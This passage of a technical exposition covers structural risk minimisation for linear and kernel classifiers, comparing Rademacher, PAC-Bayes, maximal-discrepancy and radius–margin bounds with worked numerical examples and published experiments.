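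Constants from different papers are not always comparable. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) defines the complexity with a factor of 2 and an absolute value around the sum. The absolute value adds another factor of 2 in the contraction step, so the paper's margin bound for kernel classifiers has 4B instead of the 2B above.

### Why the learned norm cannot replace B

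The bound holds for a radius B fixed before the data arrive. If training returns a classifier with norm 7.3, we cannot simply set B = 7.3, because another sample would have produced another norm. The bounds for different radii can fail on different samples, so their failure probabilities add up, as they do when we choose among classifiers.

The repair is the fixed list of radii and the unequal shares of δ described earlier. With B = 2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, … and a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)) for the k-th ball, the practitioner rounds the learned norm up to the next radius and uses

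average ramp loss + 2 · 2ᵏR/√n + √( ln(k(k+1)/δ) / 2n ).

The rounding can almost double the middle term. With n = 10,000 and R = 1, a norm of 17 is rounded up to 32, and the middle term is 0.64. A finer list, with each radius 1.1 times the previous one, has a radius of 17.4 at position 30, which lowers the middle term to 0.35. The later position raises the last term only from 0.018 to 0.022, so the finer list is better here.

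The bound from Kakade and colleagues covers all margins at once in much the same way. Its complexity term has a factor of 4 instead of 2, and it has a small extra term containing the logarithm of the logarithm of the ratio between the largest possible score and the margin.

### A worked example

In this invented example, three linear classifiers are trained on the same data, with n = 10,000, R = 1 and δ = 0.05. Their norms are 2, 8 and 32, so no rounding is necessary.

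| Norm | k | Ramp loss | 2BR/√n | Last term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.254 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.017 | 0.297 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.018 | 0.758 |

SRM selects the first classifier, although it has the highest ramp loss, because its middle term is smaller and the last term hardly varies. With 95 per cent confidence, the selected classifier misclassifies at most 25.4 per cent of new examples. The choice is not secure, because halving every penalty would change it to the second classifier.

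The oracle inequality from the previous section carries over if we halve δ, so that the bounds hold in both directions, and measure the risk of the competing candidates by the ramp loss. The change of loss matters because a classifier that makes few mistakes can still have a high ramp loss if most of its correct scores lie close to the threshold.

The penalty also depends on how the classifier is scaled. Dividing the third classifier's weights by 4 leaves all its labels unchanged and reduces its norm to 8 and its middle term to 0.16. It also divides every margin by 4, which raises the ramp loss. If enough of the original margins were above 4, the scaled-down classifier has the better bound. The practitioner may try several scalings of each candidate and keep the one with the lowest sum, because the bounds already cover all the balls on the list.

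### The scale of the inputs

The weight norm is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs. If we double every input and halve the weights, all scores stay the same, and so does the product BR. The halved norm moves one place down the list, which changes the last term very slightly. However, training on the doubled inputs does not simply halve the weights. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and an unchanged λ, doubling the inputs has the same effect as dividing λ by 4, so training produces a different classifier.

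A single long document can set R for the whole collection. Suppose 9,999 documents in the worked example have length 0.5 and one has length 1. That one document sets R to 1, and SRM selects the classifier with norm 2. Without it, R would be 0.5, the first two sums would be 0.234 and 0.217, and SRM would select the classifier with norm 8.

The third line of the derivation suggests a remedy, because it contains the sum of the squared lengths and not the largest length. Stopping there gives

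Rad(F) ≤ (B/√n) · √( average of ‖xᵢ‖² ).

In the example, the root of the average squared length is 0.5001, so the long document has almost no influence. Sutherland notes that this version also covers normally distributed inputs, which have no maximum length. The corresponding risk bound contains the average squared length under the distribution. If we use the sample average instead, we must add a term for the difference.

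A second difficulty is that R must cover future inputs as well as the training set, so the length of the longest training document is only an estimate of it. Scaling every document to length 1 avoids this problem, as does choosing R in advance and shortening any longer vector to length R. Both methods require the classifier to treat new inputs the same way.

Candidates trained on different features each need their own R. One classifier may use raw word counts, with vectors of length 200, while another uses the same documents scaled to length 1. If their weight norms are 0.05 and 10 respectively, they have the same penalty, because the product of norm and radius is 10 for both. Comparing the norms alone would favour the first classifier, whose norm is 200 times smaller.

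### The threshold

The derivation covered scores of the form w·x, but the text classifiers also have a threshold τ. Sutherland (2023), in *Margins and SVMs*, describes the usual solution, which is to append a constant 1 to every input and treat the threshold as one more weight. He also warns that putting the threshold back into an argument is sometimes harder than it looks. It works here, but it increases the penalty. The squared norm becomes ‖w‖² + τ² and the squared radius becomes R² + 1, so for R = 1 the penalty rises by 41 per cent even if τ is zero.

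Treating the threshold separately often gives a smaller penalty. The Rademacher complexity of a sum of two classes is the sum of their complexities, and constants between −T and T have complexity at most T/√n, so the middle term becomes 2(BR + T)/√n. There is no need to try a list of values for T, because T = BR + 1 is always enough. Since w·x lies between −BR and BR, once |τ| exceeds BR + 1 every example gets the same predicted label, with a margin beyond 1 in the same direction, and moving the threshold further out doesn't change the ramp loss. This choice of T does, however, make the middle term more than twice what it would be without a threshold.

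### Kernels

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that returns the inner product of two inputs after some transformation Φ into a feature space, without computing the transformation itself. The classifier has the form

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x),

and its squared norm in the feature space is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of training examples. The derivation for the norm ball used only inner products, so it holds in the feature space too, even if that space has infinitely many dimensions. The squared length of an input's image is k(x, x), and R² is the largest value that this can take. Bartlett and Mendelson state the bound with the sum of k(xᵢ, xᵢ) over the training examples, the kernel form of the average squared length.

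The radius R depends on the kernel. For document vectors of length 1, the polynomial kernel (1 + x·x′)ᵖ has k(x, x) = 2ᵖ, so R is 2 for degree 2 and 4 for degree 4. The Gaussian kernel has k(x, x) = 1, so R is 1 at every bandwidth (the distance over which similarity fades).

The bandwidth affects the penalty through the norm instead. With a very narrow bandwidth, the images of distinct training examples are almost perpendicular, and the classifier can give each one a margin of 1 by setting αᵢ equal to its label. The ramp loss is then zero, but the squared norm is n, so the middle term is 2√n/√n = 2. This makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for a classifier that has memorised the training set.

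To choose among t kernels as well as among norms, we can divide δ by t. With five kernels, this raises the last term for the first classifier in the worked example by 0.003.

### The sum of absolute weights

The Euclidean norm is not the only way to measure weights. Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to at most A, and no input coordinate exceeds C in absolute value. The largest w·s is then A times the largest coordinate of the signed sum s. Each coordinate is a random walk with steps of at most C, and the furthest of d such walks typically ends no more than C√(2n ln(2d)) from its start. Kakade and colleagues obtain the corresponding complexity, which gives the middle term

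2AC · √( 2 ln(2d) / n ).

The number of features now matters, but only through its logarithm. For 47,152 words, √(2 ln(2d)) is about 4.8.

Either version can be much smaller than the other. If every coordinate of every input is +1 or −1, and the classifier gives a weight of 1 to ten features and ignores the rest, its norm is 3.2 and R is 217, so BR is about 690 but 4.8 · AC is 48. If the inputs are instead documents of length 1 with no coordinate above 0.1, and the classifier has weights of 0.1 on 10,000 words, BR is 10 but A is 1,000, so 4.8 · AC is about 480. The sum of absolute weights suits problems where a few of many features matter, and the Euclidean norm suits those where many features contribute a little. A practitioner who doesn't know which applies can compute both, allotting half of δ to each, and use the smaller penalty for each candidate.

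### The PAC-Bayes margin bound

Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Model selection and structural risk minimization*, finds it unsatisfying that the SRM algorithm depends on its analysis, so that proving a better bound gives a better version of the algorithm. For linear classifiers, a different proof changes both the penalty's constants and how the penalty grows with the norm.

*PAC-Bayes & Margins*, by John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor, analyses a random classifier that draws a new weight vector for each prediction. The inputs and the learned weight vector w are scaled to length at most 1, and γ is the margin. Before training, the random weight vector has a standard normal distribution in every direction. After training, its distribution is unchanged perpendicular to w, but along w it is restricted to values above some point μ. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the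 two distributions, which measures how much the second differs from the first. This divergence equals the logarithm of one over the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μ, which is roughly μ²/2 for large μ.

An example with margin γ receives a push of at least μγ towards the correct label. The random classifier gets it wrong only if the normal part in the perpendicular direction outweighs this push. With μ = 3/γ, that happens about once in a thousand draws, and the divergence is roughly 9/(2γ²). If all training examples have a margin of at least γ, the random classifier's risk is at most about

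( 9/(2γ²) + ln(3√(2π)/γ) + ln((n+1)/δ) ) / n.

For other scales, R‖w‖/γ replaces 1/γ. The bound extends to w itself because whenever w makes a mistake, the random classifier is wrong at least half the time, so the risk of w is at most twice the random classifier's risk.

In the setting of the worked example, a classifier with norm 8 and no margin below 1 gets a guarantee of 0.061 after doubling, compared with 0.172 from the Rademacher bound for a fixed ball of radius 8. The main term here grows with R²‖w‖²/n and not with R‖w‖/√n, which is an advantage while the norm is small. At norm 32 the order reverses, with 0.93 against 0.65. (The product R²‖w‖² also appears in the radius–margin bound on the leave-one-out error of support vector machines.)

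The doubling loosens the bound substantially when some examples have small margins. A second theorem in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* avoids it by concentrating the random weights more closely around w, which makes the divergence about four times as large. If a fifth of the examples have a margin below 1 and the norm is 8, this theorem bounds the risk at about 0.43, while the Rademacher bound gives 0.37. The PAC-Bayes bound has much smaller constants than earlier margin bounds, but the Rademacher bound is tighter for some candidates. *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* later replaced the optimisation implicit in the Langford–Shawe-Taylor bound with an explicit formula, and found PAC-Bayes margin bounds significantly tighter than those derived from the margin version of the VC dimension.

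### Norm or squared norm

The Rademacher penalty is proportional to the norm, but support vector machines add the squared norm to the hinge loss. Blanchard, Bousquet and Massart (2008), in *Statistical Performance of Support Vector Machines*, examine whether the square is necessary. They first note that a support vector machine is a form of SRM over norm balls. It chooses the ball and the classifier together, with a penalty of Λr² for the ball of radius r, where Λ is the strength of the penalty.

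Their theorem gives an oracle inequality for penalties of the form Λφ(M‖w‖), where M is the input radius in feature space and φ is any non-decreasing function with φ(0) = 0 and φ(x) ≥ x for x ≥ ½. Both φ(x) = x and φ(x) = 2x² qualify. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the best competitor's penalty, so the lighter, linear penalty gives a better guarantee for large norms. They conclude that the traditional squared penalty may be too heavy.

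A better upper bound does not prove that the linear penalty selects better classifiers. As Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge, that would require a lower bound on the risk under the quadratic penalty. They point to least-squares regression with normally distributed noise, where such lower bounds exist and lighter penalties do adapt better. The theorem also requires the probability of either label to stay a fixed distance away from one half at every input. The analysis omits the threshold, although practitioners rarely train support vector machines without one. The smallest permitted Λ contains an unspecified constant, so the theorem describes how the penalty should grow but gives no number to use in a selection rule.

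If the loss is convex, a classifier with nonzero w that minimises the average loss plus μ‖w‖ also minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = μ/‖w‖. A practitioner who trains with many values of λ therefore obtains the same candidates with either penalty. However, the candidate selected for a given constant depends on which penalty is used. If the linear and quadratic penalties are both 0.04 at a norm of 2, they are 0.16 and 0.64 respectively at a norm of 8.

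### Two uses in 2026

*Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies a bound of this kind to a classifier that recognises APDS, a rare genetic immune disorder, from the symptoms in a patient's records. The cohort has 222 patients. The model is a logistic regression with additional features for combinations of symptoms. With ten symptoms, it has 55 features if it includes pairs and 1,023 if it includes every combination.

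In discussing SRM, they compare a VC bound, which grows with the square root of the number of features, with a Rademacher bound for weights whose absolute values have a limited sum. Going from pairs of symptoms to all combinations multiplies the VC bound by 4.3 and the Rademacher bound by only 1.3. They use this to explain why regularised models can include combinations of many symptoms without overfitting badly. The comparison assumes that the sum of absolute weights stays the same as features are added, which is plausible if only a few combinations matter.

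The bound explains the method, but Alsaidi and colleagues did not use it to choose the model. They settled on pairs of symptoms, with a penalty on the squared norm, after experiments on synthetic data and eight public health datasets. They could hardly have used the bound to choose with so few patients. For ten symptoms and their pairs, with the absolute weights summing to only 1, the middle term from Kakade and colleagues is already 0.41.

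*Elite-Driven Support Vector Machines for Classification* (Jafari Jozani and Moeinianfar, 2026) uses the radius of the norm ball to compare an ordinary support vector machine with one trained to stay close to an earlier, trusted classifier on selected examples near the decision boundary. The risk bound contains a complexity term that depends on the effective radius of the ball in which the trained classifier must lie. This radius is smaller for the new method if the total mismatch with the trusted classifier on the selected examples is less than the total training loss of the reference solution, but the bound also contains a bias term that grows with the mismatch.

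## Measuring the penalty on the training data

The formula 2BR/√n depends on the inputs only through their radius R (or, in the refined version, their average squared length), so it has to be large enough for the worst arrangement of inputs within that radius. Koltchinskii describes the ideal penalty for a class as the largest gap between risk and empirical risk within the class, averaged over samples. Nobody can compute this, because it depends on the unknown distribution, and a chain of upper bounds can give a value far above it. The alternative is to keep the norm balls as the classes but replace the formula with a measurement, on the training examples, of how well each ball can fit noise.

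### Random labels

By the ghost-sample argument, the expected largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. When the loss counts mistakes, we can measure this quantity by training. Replace every training label with the result of a fair coin flip, find the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on these random labels, and repeat with new coin flips. If e is the average of these lowest error rates, then

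penalty = 1 − 2e.

The penalty again ranges from 0 for a single fixed classifier to 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of labels. If the best classifiers in a norm ball get 40 per cent of the random labels wrong, the penalty is 0.20.

This penalty does not depend on the real labels, because flipping a label with probability one half makes it random whatever its original value. Unlabelled documents from the same source would therefore work equally well for measuring it.

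The bound also needs a term for chance, because both the largest gap and the measured penalty vary from sample to sample. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n and the penalty by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality, with half of δ for each, then gives

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + penalty + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

for every h in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 4.1/√n. This is for a penalty averaged over all coin flips. Koltchinskii's original Rademacher penalty uses a single draw of the signs, and the corresponding term is about 6.4/√n. In practice people average over a limited number of draws. *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (2019) does this with a further term that depends on the number of draws.

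### Flipping half of the labels

Bartlett and colleagues, whose theorem turns any good error estimate into a penalty, proposed a second measurement, the maximal discrepancy. It is the largest amount by which any classifier in the class has a higher error on the first half of the sample than on the second. A large discrepancy means that the class contains classifiers that do well on one set of examples and badly on another from the same distribution, which is necessary for overfitting.

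We can find this classifier by ordinary training after flipping the labels in the first half of the sample. Flipping turns every mistake there into a correct answer and vice versa, so a classifier with error rates a and b on the two halves now has an overall error rate of (1 − a + b)/2. Minimising this rate maximises a − b. If the lowest error rate on the altered sample is e′, the maximal discrepancy is 1 − 2e′.

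This is the same formula as for random labels. The two methods differ only in how many labels they flip, which is exactly half for the discrepancy and a random number for the Rademacher penalty. The bound for the discrepancy has the same last term.

Anguita, Ghio and colleagues compared the two penalties in *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation*, using artificial data where every input is either +1 or −1. In one dataset the input determines the label, and in the other the labels are evenly mixed at both inputs. With ten examples, the Rademacher penalty is 0.375 on both datasets. The discrepancy, averaged over all ways of halving the sample, is 0.286 on the first and 0.390 on the second. It is lower on the first because flipping exactly half of the labels tends to flip about half of them at each input, which leaves less of a pattern to fit. With thirty examples,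 the discrepancy is still clearly smaller than the Rademacher penalty on the first dataset (0.152 against 0.210), but the two are almost equal on the second.

They also tried splitting the sample into halves that were as similar as possible. On the artificial data both penalties fell to zero, and on two image datasets the smaller penalties mostly led to better choices. They call this a heuristic. The proof treats the two halves as a training sample and an independent ghost sample, but deliberately matched halves differ less than independent samples do.

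### A support vector machine with a fixed norm ball

Anguita, Ridella and Zunino (2002), in *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning for Support Vector Machines*, had already used the maximal discrepancy to set the parameters of support vector machines. Anguita, Ghio and Ridella (2010), in *Maximal Discrepancy for Support Vector Machines*, developed a more rigorous version, and in the same year they used it for model selection with Greco and Oneto.

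Their first change concerns how the machine controls its weights. A standard support vector machine minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss, and the practitioner tunes C. But a value of C does not define a class of classifiers. The norm that results from it depends on the labels, so training with the same C on flipped labels would usually end at a different norm, and the measured penalty would belong to a different ball. Anguita and colleagues therefore minimise the hinge loss alone, subject to

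‖w‖ ≤ w_MAX.

The ball is now the same for the real and the flipped labels. This form of training, called Ivanov regularisation, is less common, but *In-sample Model Selection for Support Vector Machines* (Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, 2011) proved that standard solvers can handle it.

The distances between positive and negative training examples indicate which values of w_MAX are worth trying. If a positive and a negative example both have a margin of at least 1, their scores differ by at least 2, so they are at least 2/‖w‖ apart. Let d_max be the largest distance between two training examples with opposite labels, and d_min the smallest. If w_MAX is below 2/d_max, no two examples with opposite labels can both have a margin of at least 1. A w_MAX of 2/d_min is large enough for any single pair, even the closest. For document vectors of length 1 without negative entries, d_max is at most 1.41,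 so the search can start at about 1.4. If the closest pair is 0.2 apart, the search ends at 10. Separating all pairs at once may take a larger norm than 2/d_min. If the data are separable, the exact limit is 2/D, where D is the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes (the smallest convex regions that contain them). Beyond this value the training loss is already zero and only the penalty can grow.

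These distances depend on the sample, so they should only determine which part of a list of radii to search. The list and each radius's share of δ must be fixed before seeing the sample.

The procedure is then as follows.

1. For each w_MAX on the list, train on the real labels and record the average loss.
2. Shuffle the examples, flip the labels of the first half, train again with the same w_MAX and compute the discrepancy 1 − 2e′, where e′ is now the lowest average loss on the altered sample.
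3. Repeat the second step m times and average the discrepancies.
4. Add the average loss, the average discrepancy and 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).
5. Keep the w_MAX with the smallest total.

The guarantee holds for any m, even m = 1. Averaging makes the penalty depend less on one unlucky division of the sample. If every w_MAX has an equal share of δ, the last term is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the choice. The table gives an invented example with n = 400.

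| w_MAX | Loss, real labels | Loss, flipped labels | Discrepancy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The procedure selects w_MAX = 3. With δ = 0.05 divided among the three values, the last term is 0.23, so the guarantee for the selected classifier is 0.49.

### Why the hinge loss breaks the theorem

The theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, so that no single example can change the average loss by more than 1/n. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified example can outweigh all the others, and McDiarmid's inequality no longer gives the last term of the bound.

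The flipping trick also fails, because it requires the losses for a label and its opposite to add up to 1, as they do when the loss counts mistakes. Half the hinge loss has this property for margins between −1 and 1, but outside that range the sum is greater than 1. The ramp loss from the previous section is bounded but also lacks this property, because an example exactly on the threshold has a ramp loss of 1 under either label.

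Anguita and colleagues therefore replace the hinge loss with a "soft" loss. For an example with margin z, it is

1 if z ≤ −1, (1 − z)/2 if −1 < z < 1, and 0 if z ≥ 1.

The soft loss stays between 0 and 1, and the losses for opposite labels add up to 1. However, a mistake close to the threshold has a soft loss of only about ½, so a bound on the average soft loss must be doubled to bound the error rate. In the invented example, the bound on the error rate becomes 0.98, which is almost vacuous, although the three sums can still be used to rank the candidates.

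### Removing badly misclassified points

The soft loss is not convex, so finding its exact minimum is infeasible even for moderately sized samples. Anguita and colleagues instead use a technique they call peeling, in which they train with the hinge loss and look for examples with a margin below −1, the only ones on which the soft loss differs from half the hinge loss. They remove the worst of these, train again on the rest, and repeat until no remaining example has a margin below −1. For the real labels, they count each removed example with the full loss of 1, which gives an upper bound on the lowest training loss. For the flipped labels, they leave the removed examples out of the sum, which is meant to give a value no higher than the true minimum, and so a discrepancy no smaller than the true one.

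Without peeling, about 4 per cent of the repetitions gave a negative discrepancy. These values must be wrong, because a classifier that scores every example 0 has a loss of ½ on both halves and so a discrepancy of 0.

The theorem behind peeling assumes that the soft losses of all the examples are known, but in practice the hinge-loss solution determines which examples are removed. As a result, the method can understate the penalty, even though it was designed to overstate it. Suppose there are ten examples on a line: four with label +1 at 0.1, four with label −1 at −0.1, and two with label −1 at 1. With w_MAX = 10, hinge-loss training returns w = 0 and a threshold that labels everything −1. No margin is below −1, so peeling removes nothing and reports an average soft loss of 0.4. But a classifier with w = 10 that separates the first eight examples and misclassifies the other two has an average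 soft loss of 0.2. If these were the flipped labels, the measured discrepancy would be 0.2 instead of 0.6.

Anguita, Ghio and colleagues later replaced the soft loss with a trimmed hinge loss in *In-Sample Model Selection for Trimmed Hinge Loss Support Vector Machine* (2012). This variant selected better classifiers on microarray data, which record the activity of thousands of genes for a small number of patients.

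### What the measurement gains

A penalty measured on the training data can be far smaller than the one the norm formula gives. For example, if ten training examples have input +1 and ten have input −1, a linear classifier with a threshold can label these inputs in only four ways, however large its weight. The Rademacher penalty is therefore 0.246 for every w_MAX of at least 1. The norm formula, adjusted for the gentler slope of the soft loss, is BR/√n. Even for a classifier without a threshold, it gives a penalty of 2.2 at a norm of 10 and 22 at a norm of 100.

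Measuring the penalty also avoids some difficulties with the formula. It doesn't require knowing R, so one long document cannot determine the penalty for the whole collection, and future inputs may be longer than any in the sample. The threshold needs no separate term because retraining adjusts it along with the weights.

But the measured penalty still covers every classifier in the ball, including many that no sensible training method would return. *Complexity regularization via localized random penalties* reduces the penalty by computing it over only the classifiers in the class that fit the real data well. This makes it much smaller when the best classifier in the class has a low risk.

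### What it costs

The 2010 experiments used 30 shuffles. For ten values of w_MAX, the procedure then takes 310 minimisations, 10 on the real labels and 300 on flipped ones. With peeling, each minimisation can take several trainings. Five-fold cross-validation over the same ten values takes 50 trainings plus a final one. The later comparison used 40 shuffles for the discrepancy and 100 random draws for the Rademacher penalty. With 100 draws, the Rademacher penalty would need about a thousand minimisations here. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) also describes the simulation as computationally demanding.

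Incomplete minimisation is a more serious problem than the computing time. On the real labels it does little harm to the guarantee, which covers every classifier in the ball, optimal or not. On random or flipped labels it makes e or e′ too high and the penalty too small, so the guarantee may fail. It can also change the selection if the solver falls further short of the minimum for some radii than for others. For regression, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, in *Structural Risk Minimization and Rademacher Complexity for Regression*, alternate between the convex and concave parts of the problem. They say this usually reaches a good local minimum, though in general not the global one.

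Bartlett and colleagues argue, as a partial defence, that if the training algorithm falls short only because it searches a smaller class within the stated one, the theorem still applies to that smaller class. This works if the algorithm searches the same smaller class whatever the labels are, which is hard to establish for a method that stops at local minima. Koltchinskii solves the problem by computing the penalty over a finite pool of classifiers that training has generated and finding the maximum by checking each one.

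Exact minimisation is infeasible for deep networks. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) notes that ordinary training can approximate the search over the class. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an empirical alternative to Rademacher complexity that also uses random labels.

### When to use it

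The method is most attractive when there are few examples, because retraining is fast and a validation set would take a large share of the data. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues recommend it especially for data with few examples and many dimensions, such as microarray data, where they found that it can be better than cross-validation at selecting a classifier (*In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Model Selection and Error Estimation*, 2012).

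Luca Oneto, a co-author of several of these papers, later reviewed the wider field. In *Model selection and error estimation without the agonizing pain*, Oneto argues that statistical learning theory has long had a reputation for being too abstract to apply, and sets out to make its bounds usable for both selecting a model and estimating its error. In *Complexity-Based Methods* (2020), Oneto bases penalties like these on the size of the set of rules the algorithm chose from, because a low training error is more likely to be luck when the set is larger.

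That reasoning requires a set of classifiers that can be specified, such as a norm ball. When the set is hard to specify, the practitioner can use a bound based on algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained classifier changes when one training example changes. PAC-Bayes bounds are the natural choice for classifiers that make randomised predictions.

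## Penalty constants, loose bounds and where the minimum falls

A penalty from the norm formula can be many times larger than the gap between training and test error that it is meant to bound. The resulting guarantee is too loose to be useful, but the bound can still select the best classifier, because selection depends only on which candidate has the smallest sum of training error and penalty. Even if the bounds for ten candidates are all vacuous, the best candidate is chosen as long as its bound is the lowest.

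### Which errors in a penalty change the choice

Adding the same constant to every candidate's bound does not change which one SRM selects, but multiplying the penalty by a constant can. The three invented linear classifiers with norms 2, 8 and 32 had totals of 0.254, 0.297 and 0.758, so SRM selected the one with norm 2. Halving the norm term 2BR/√n reduces the totals to about 0.234, 0.217 and 0.438, so SRM selects the one with norm 8 instead. If the norm term is multiplied by c, SRM selects norm 2 when c is above about 0.64, norm 8 when c is between about 0.04 and 0.64, and norm 32 when c is below about 0.04.

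The theoretical value of c depends partly on how the bound is proved. The factors of 2 and 4 in published bounds and the rounding of norms are unrelated to the documents being classified.

We can work out how much a bad penalty may cost. Let eₖ be the excess of candidate k's penalty over its true gap, so that its sum equals L(ĥₖ) + eₖ. SRM's choice ĥ, with excess ê, has the smallest sum, and therefore

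L(ĥ) − L(ĥₖ) ≤ eₖ − ê.

SRM's choice can be worse than the oracle's by at most the difference between the largest and smallest excesses. If every candidate has an excess of 3, SRM chooses as well as the oracle, but if the excesses range from 0 to 0.1, its choice can be worse by up to 0.1.

Suppose the true gaps of the three classifiers are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, a quarter of their norm terms. Their ramp-loss risks are then 0.21, 0.16 and 0.26. The full penalty selects the first classifier, which has a risk of 0.21, and gives a valid guarantee of 0.254. A penalty of a quarter of the norm term plus 1 gives vacuous bounds of 1.21, 1.16 and 1.26, but it selects the second classifier, which has the lowest risk.

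### The radius–margin bound

Support vector machines provide the best-known case of a loose bound that people use for choosing. Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every example is a fold of its own, gives an almost unbiased estimate of the risk but takes n trainings. The radius–margin bound needs only one:

number of leave-one-out errors ≤ 4R²‖w‖².

Guermeur and Monfrini, in *Radius-Margin Bound on the Leave-One-Out Error of the LLW-M-SVM*, call the radius-margin bound the most popular of several such bounds. It applies to a support vector machine that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Here R is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains the training inputs (or their images in the feature space), wherever its centre lies.

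MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* gives a short proof. In outline, and for a classifier without a threshold, it runs as follows.

1. The learned weights have the form w = α₁y₁x₁ + … + αₙyₙxₙ, with no αᵢ negative. Only examples with a margin of exactly 1, the support vectors, have a positive αᵢ. Leaving out any other example doesn't change the classifier, so it causes no error.
2. The αᵢ add up to ‖w‖². This is because ‖w‖² is the sum of the terms αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ), and yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 1 wherever αᵢ is positive.
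3. Training chooses the αᵢ to maximise W = Σαᵢ − ½‖Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ‖². Leaving out example p forces αₚ to be zero, which lowers the maximum by some amount. That amount is at most ½αₚ²‖xₚ‖², the cost of deleting αₚ from the full solution.
4. The amount is also at least (1 − z)²/(2‖xₚ‖²), the gain from adding example p back to the solution found without it. Here z is the margin of example p under the classifier that never saw it.
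5. If that classifier gets example p wrong, z is at most 0. Comparing the two limits then gives αₚ ≥ 1/‖xₚ‖².

Each error therefore contributes at least 1/‖xₚ‖² to a total of ‖w‖², so the number of errors is at most ‖w‖² times the largest squared input length. With a threshold, the αᵢ of the positive and negative examples must have equal sums, so we cannot change one αᵢ alone. Distances between examples then replace input lengths in the bound. No distance exceeds the diameter 2R, so the squared distances are at most 4R², which gives the factor of 4.

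All the candidates here have zero training error, so choosing by this bound means choosing the smallest R²‖w‖². For a Gaussian kernel, this product is smallest at some intermediate bandwidth. A very narrow kernel needs a large norm ‖w‖. A very wide one maps the points close together in feature space, which shrinks R but requires an even larger norm to separate them.

Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, plotted R²‖w‖² against kernel bandwidth for handwritten postal digits, separating 0–4 from 5–9 with 317 training examples at a time. The plot's scale runs to 18,000, an impossible number of errors on 317 examples, but the minimum fell at the right bandwidth. The values were so high partly because a wide kernel maps the data into a very flat ellipsoid, and the radius of the enclosing sphere reflects only the ellipsoid's longest direction. Rescaling the data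 to fill a box brought the values down to a scale of about 120, and the curve then resembled the test error. A third criterion, based on the distance from each support vector to combinations of the others, predicted the test error almost exactly. The tighter criteria also chose good bandwidths in these experiments.

### Tighter versions that chose worse

Real data are seldom separable, so a support vector machine allows each example some hinge loss ξᵢ, also called slack. The linear-slack machine minimises ½‖w‖² + CΣξᵢ, and the squared-slack machine minimises ½‖w‖² + (C/2)Σξᵢ². The radius–margin bound does not hold for linear slack, but giving each example its own extra coordinate of size 1/√C restores it for squared slack. A weight on that coordinate makes up the missing margin, so every margin is at least 1. The squared norm becomes V = ‖w‖² + CΣξᵢ², and the squared radius rises from R²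 to about R² + 1/C.

Chung, Kao and colleagues (2002), in *Radius Margin Bounds for Support Vector Machines with the RBF Kernel*, compared this bound with two tighter ones. The squared distance between two examples in the enlarged space is at most 4R² + 2/C, and using that directly replaces 1/C by 1/(2C). A different argument, about how far an example's score moves when it is left out, gives 1/(4C). The three versions are thus

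4(R² + 1/C)V, 4(R² + 1/(2C))V and 4(R² + 1/(4C))V,

where the first is approximate. The table gives the test error, in per cent, when each version chooses the bandwidth and C stays fixed.

| Data | Lowest test error available | Loosest, 1/C | Middle, 1/(2C) | Tightest, 1/(4C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 11.2 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| image | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 27.2 |
| splice | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
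| waveform | 9.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| tree | 10.5 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

The versions of the bound did equally well on two of the five datasets and equally badly on a third, "tree". On the other two, the loosest version was best. When C was chosen with the bandwidth fixed, the errors on "image" were 3.0, 3.7 and 5.6 per cent, from the loosest version to the tightest. On "splice" they were about 10, 12.5 and 48 per cent, and the tightest version was hardly better than guessing.

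Chung and colleagues explain this by what happens at the ends of the search range. As the bandwidth grows without limit, the images of all the examples merge into one point and the classifier gives every input the same label. R² tends to zero and V tends to 4C times n₊n₋/n, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. If the labels are evenly divided, the three bounds tend to 4n, 2n and n errors. The tightest is exact in this case, because removing one example from a balanced set leaves the other label in the majority, so every leave-one-out prediction is wrong. But at sensible bandwidths all three bounds are very loose, and the tightest can be higher than it is at enormous bandwidths. On "image" it has two local minima, a good one at a small bandwidth and a lower one at an enormous bandwidth. The 1/C term in the loosest bound raises its value at enormous bandwidths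 enough to prevent this.

The same thing happens with C. The bound greatly overestimates the errors when some αᵢ are large, which occurs only at large C, so the minimum shifts towards values of C that are too small. A larger multiple of 1/C moves it back. Chung and colleagues prove that each tightening of the bound lowers the chosen C, and they conclude that the position of the minimum may matter more than tightness. Tightening lowered the bound everywhere, but it reduced the excesses eₖ mainly for the bad candidates, which made the excess less even across candidates.

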